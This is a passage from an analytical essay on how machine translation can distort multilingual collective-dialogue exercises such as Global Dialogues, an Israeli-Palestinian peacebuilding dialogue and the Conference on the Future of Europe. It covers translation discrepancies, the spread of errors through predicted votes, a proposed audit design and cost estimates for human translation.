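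The language versions of a question can also stop matching after people have reviewed them. Once the organizer has had the discussion guide translated, editing one language version does not update the others. If the organizer adds "without asking you" to the English question at the last minute, someone has to make the same change by hand in the other six languages.

Some of the project's best-known figures probably don't depend on translated answers. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants in the sixth round, on AI agents, preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings. This looks like a fixed-choice question, where only the question needs translating. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* contrasts trust in AI companies in Asia, at 31.9%, with a reverse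 pattern in Europe. The same translation offsets as in Meta's surveys could affect that comparison, because the two regions presumably answered in different mixes of languages. Neither post describes the translation, and a reader commented on the first to ask where to find the methods.

Translated answers matter more for the open questions, where the platform ranks answers by how many other people agree with them. Agnew, the project's research director, writes that the project uses the dialogues as "ground truth" for evaluating AI models. If translation drops a condition from an answer and the answer still ranks highly, it could become part of the standard for judging a model. The sixth round also informed the Stanford industry-wide forum of November 2025.

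### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a process run with the Alliance for Middle East Peace from April to July 2024. It began with separate single-language dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

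The first of the separate dialogues shows how much can depend on one word, even without translation. Participants listed "red lines", things they would not accept from the other side, and a prominent one was "the justification for the attack on October 7". When facilitators and stakeholders discussed the results, some worried that this would forbid people to explain why the attack had happened. The group agreed that a justification claims the attack was morally right, whereas an explanation only analyses its causes. Software that translates live cannot clarify a word's meaning through this kind of discussion.

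For the joint dialogue, the team wrote the questions in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers improve the translations. Google Translate also translated the answers in real time, with no human review. As a safeguard, the team told participants that software was translating and asked them to write clearly and concisely. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the live translations may not always have captured the intended meaning. They don't say whether voters saw the original answers beside the translations.

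After the vote, a GPT-4 model condensed the answers with the broadest support into a few statements, with instructions to keep participants' own wording. The team had tested several versions of this step beforehand, with the model's instructions and examples either in English or in the participants' language. Native speakers judged which output best reflected the original statements, without knowing which version had produced it, and always preferred the one with instructions and examples in their own language. This is a good reason to write instructions in the language of the answers, but the test didn't measure how often the output was wrong, and even the preferred version may still distort what people wrote. Konya and colleagues don't give the number of judges.

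Native speakers then compared the final statements with one another and with the original answers, and representatives of all sides had to accept them. Finally, every participant could vote on every statement, and no votes were predicted. Each of the ten published statements had the support of at least 84% of every group.

Konya and colleagues print these statements in all three languages, so readers of Hebrew or Arabic can check them. Some differences remained after the review.

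| English version | Arabic version, literally | Hebrew version, literally |
|---|---|---|
| Create an international fund to build foundations for a comprehensive solution | ... for a comprehensive, long-term solution | ... for a long-term solution |
| We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | We must all demand ... | We must call for ... |
| We all must recognize the right of self-determination for both peoples | Recognition of the right ... | We must recognize ... |

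None of these differences reverses a statement's meaning, and the reviewers may have preferred natural phrasing to an exact match. But a long-term solution need not be comprehensive, since it could settle water use for fifty years and leave the borders open. "Call for" is also milder than "demand", and the statement on occupation had the lowest minimum support, 84%. The published figures don't show whether a stronger Hebrew verb would have lowered it further.

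If carefully reviewed translations differ this much, the unreviewed ones probably differed more, and perhaps more for one side than the other. Shawn Guttman, who runs a separate peace project that uses language models, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) that such models work better in Hebrew than in Arabic. It is unclear whether Google Translate had the same weakness. The team gave each group equal influence on the results, whatever its size, but that doesn't help people whose answers reach the other side in a worse translation.

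The alliance has continued the work under the name AI Pulse. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the alliance began a process with the Israeli public in 2025 and planned a parallel one with the Palestinian public. Because the processes are separate, they don't require live translation between the two publics, but the alliance's long-term goal is further dialogue across the border.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe

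The European platform opened on April 19, 2021. People could post ideas in any of the 24 official languages, and others could endorse or comment on them. Readers who didn't know the language of a post could click a button for an automatic translation, according to the European Commission's *Un dialog incluziv cu cetățenii europeni datorită eTranslation*, the Romanian version of an article about the platform.

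Having to ask for a translation is a safeguard. A Romanian who clicks the button under a Finnish post knows she is reading a machine translation, and a Finnish speaker can read the original. On Remesh, by contrast, translated and original answers appear together in the voter's language. Discussions on the European platform also didn't have to move quickly. People could return to them days later, and an author whose idea got confused replies could explain it in a comment.

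The button also has a drawback. Some readers will scroll past a post in a language they can't read, so an idea in Maltese probably gets fewer endorsements than the same idea in English. If analysts use endorsements to decide which ideas to report, their selection will partly reflect how many participants read each language. The article doesn't say how anyone analysed the contributions, in which language, or whether anyone checked the translations.

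The Romanian article is a machine translation by eTranslation and contains one ungrammatical phrase, roughly "other topics or cross-cutting", which a reader can easily correct. It ends with a link to the original and a notice that the translation is meant to give a general understanding of the page. The European Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body, similarly warns that the accuracy of machine translation varies with the type of text and the pair of languages. Both notices are sensible, but a general understanding may not be enough for someone deciding whether to endorse a proposal with two conditions.

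### Predicted votes

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that on Remesh, the published agreement with an answer combines the votes people cast with predicted ones. A mistranslation can therefore affect the results for people who never saw it.

The predictions can easily outnumber the votes. If, for example, 1,000 people each write one answer to a question and vote on 20 answers by others, they cast 20,000 of about one million possible votes. The software has to predict the other 98%.

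Konya and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on policies for AI assistants, report that Remesh combined a language model with a latent factor model for this. A latent factor model gives every person and every answer a position on one or more scales that it works out from the votes. The 2025 paper gives the formula of one such model, which the team used for ranking answers:

predicted vote ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ · *f*ₛ

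Here μ is the general tendency to agree, *i*ₚ is person *p*'s tendency to agree with anything, and *i*ₛ is the popularity of statement *s*. The last term is high when the person and the statement are on the same side of a dispute. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1.

Suppose a Brazilian participant writes, "An AI may book my flights, but it must ask before it pays." With faithful translations, 16 of 20 voters would agree. But the Turkish translation omits everything after the comma, so the two voters who read it in Turkish vote against it instead of for it. This error can spread in three ways.

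- The statement's popularity falls. Agreement drops from 16 of 20 to 14 of 20, and *i*ₛ falls for everybody, including people who would have read the original Portuguese.
- The statement seems to divide people. If Turkish readers already differ from the others on some issues, the model may give the statement a position on the opposite side from them. It then predicts that most other Turkish readers would reject it too. If there are 100 of them, two votes have determined the recorded opinion of a hundred people.
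- The two voters seem to hold views they don't hold. The model moves their own positions (*f*ₚ) towards people who oppose AI agents, which changes its predictions of how they would vote on other answers, even perfectly translated ones.

Polis is simpler in this respect, since it fills a gap with the average vote on the statement.

The language model may reduce the error or add to it, because Remesh says its predictions draw on the meaning of each response as well as on the votes. If the model reads the original Portuguese, which includes the missing condition, the two misleading votes may have less effect on its predictions. If it reads a translation with the same mistake, those votes will fit the text completely. The platform's public descriptions don't specify which text the model reads.

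Averaging over many answers doesn't help here, because organizers usually publish the highest-ranked answers one by one.

In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogue, participants could have used the final vote to reject an unpopular idea that a bad translation had made look popular. The vote could not have corrected the opposite error, because an idea that lost support through a bad translation would have been dropped earlier without anyone noticing.

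The team also used a second ranking that could recover such ideas. The first ranking used the lowest predicted agreement in any group, so a wrong prediction for one group could eliminate an answer. The team therefore added answers that scored well in the latent factor model, meaning they had high popularity (*i*ₛ) and a position near the middle of the dispute (*f*ₛ close to 0). This helps when the prediction is wrong for, say, one age group. It helps much less with a translation error, because language and political side largely coincided in this dialogue. An answer badly translated only into Hebrew would appear to divide Israelis from Palestinians, so it would score lower in both rankings.

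### An audit of translated answers

A research team with the exported data could measure how often this happens, much as native speakers could check a sample of Rappler's transcripts. A professional would translate a random sample of answers in each language without seeing the machine's version, and bilingual judges would check whether each translation kept the original's stance, strength and conditions. The judges should see the translations unlabeled and in mixed order. If they found errors in 2% of the professional translations and 5% of the machine translations, only the difference of three percentage points would count against the software.

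With 10 errors in 200 answers, the error rate is 5%. The uncertainty follows from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, in which *p* is the error rate, *n* the number of answers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, this gives a range of 2.7% to 9.0%, which is precise enough to tell a good translation system from a terrible one.

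| Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 3 to 9% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 7 to 15% |
| 40 of 800 | 5% | 4 to 7% |

Comparing languages is harder. If the judges find 10 errors in 200 Spanish answers and 20 in 200 Arabic ones, the Arabic error rate is twice the Spanish one, but a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. A team that expects such gaps should take larger samples from the languages it worries about most.

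The export apparently contains each answer's translation into the organizer's main language only, which could mislead an auditor. Seven languages make 42 directions of translation, and if the main language is English, the file covers six of them. An audit of those six would test what the analysts read, but not what a Turkish voter saw of a Portuguese answer, which is the text that affects the votes. To make that text auditable, the organizers would have to save every translation that voters saw. Translating the answers again later with the same software is a poor substitute, since the vendor may have updated it.

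Outsiders could do part of this work if the project's released files keep the original answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* promises that the dataset will always be open to anyone. OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* reports that more than 400 people from over 30 countries registered to build visualizations, benchmarks and other projects from the data. Some of them surely read two of the seven languages. The challenge didn't ask entrants to check the translations, but they could have done so.

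None of the accounts of the three exercises reports an audit like this, and the nearest related work comes from other settings. In *DiaBLa* (2019), French and English speakers chatted through translation software and rated each other's translated sentences. They judged only the translated text, so they could catch nonsense but not a sensible sentence with the wrong meaning. Čechovič (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, recorded meetings in which participants used 12 languages and relied on machine translation, including simulated refugee-support meetings run by staff of an integration centre. Looking for misunderstandings is close to what an audit needs, but voters on Remesh can't ask what someone meant, as people in a meeting can.

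*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a review of software for online debate, calls automatic translation "fairly reliable" and notes that research now concentrates on languages with little training data. That is a fair starting assumption for short answers in widely spoken languages, but it describes translation in general. An answer that is well translated by that standard can still lack the condition that decided somebody's vote.

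### What human translation would cost

Remesh advertises that clients can analyse answers "without needing a translator standing over your shoulder". The table shows the estimated cost of using translators for one round of Global Dialogues, assuming 1,000 participants spread evenly over seven languages including English, ten open questions, 30 words per answer and a price of 15 cents a word.

| Human translation of | Words | Cost |
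|---|---|---|
| A sample of 200 answers in each of six languages, into English | 36,000 | $5,400 |
| All answers in those six languages, into English | About 257,000 | About $39,000 |
| Every answer, into all six other languages | 1.8 million | $270,000 |

The audit would also need judges. If two people each compared all 1,200 sampled answers with the machine's version, at a minute and a half per answer, they would spend 60 hours in total. Checking the professional translations as well would double that. The audit would still cost far less than translating every answer into English.

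The main obstacle to human translation in the live vote is time rather than money. At 2,500 words a day, one translator would need 720 days to translate 1.8 million words, while participants expect to vote a few minutes after they write. An organizer who wants human translations has to split the session in two, with days or weeks between writing and voting, and will lose some participants in between. Remesh would not prevent this, because it also allows sessions in which people take part at different times.

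A cheaper compromise is to let software translate during the vote and pay people to check only the answers that might appear in the results. Ten answers to each of ten questions would total 3,000 words, and translating them into the other six languages would cost $2,700. The organizer should include a few answers that readers of one language rejected and everyone else liked, because those are the most likely to have lost support through a mistranslation.
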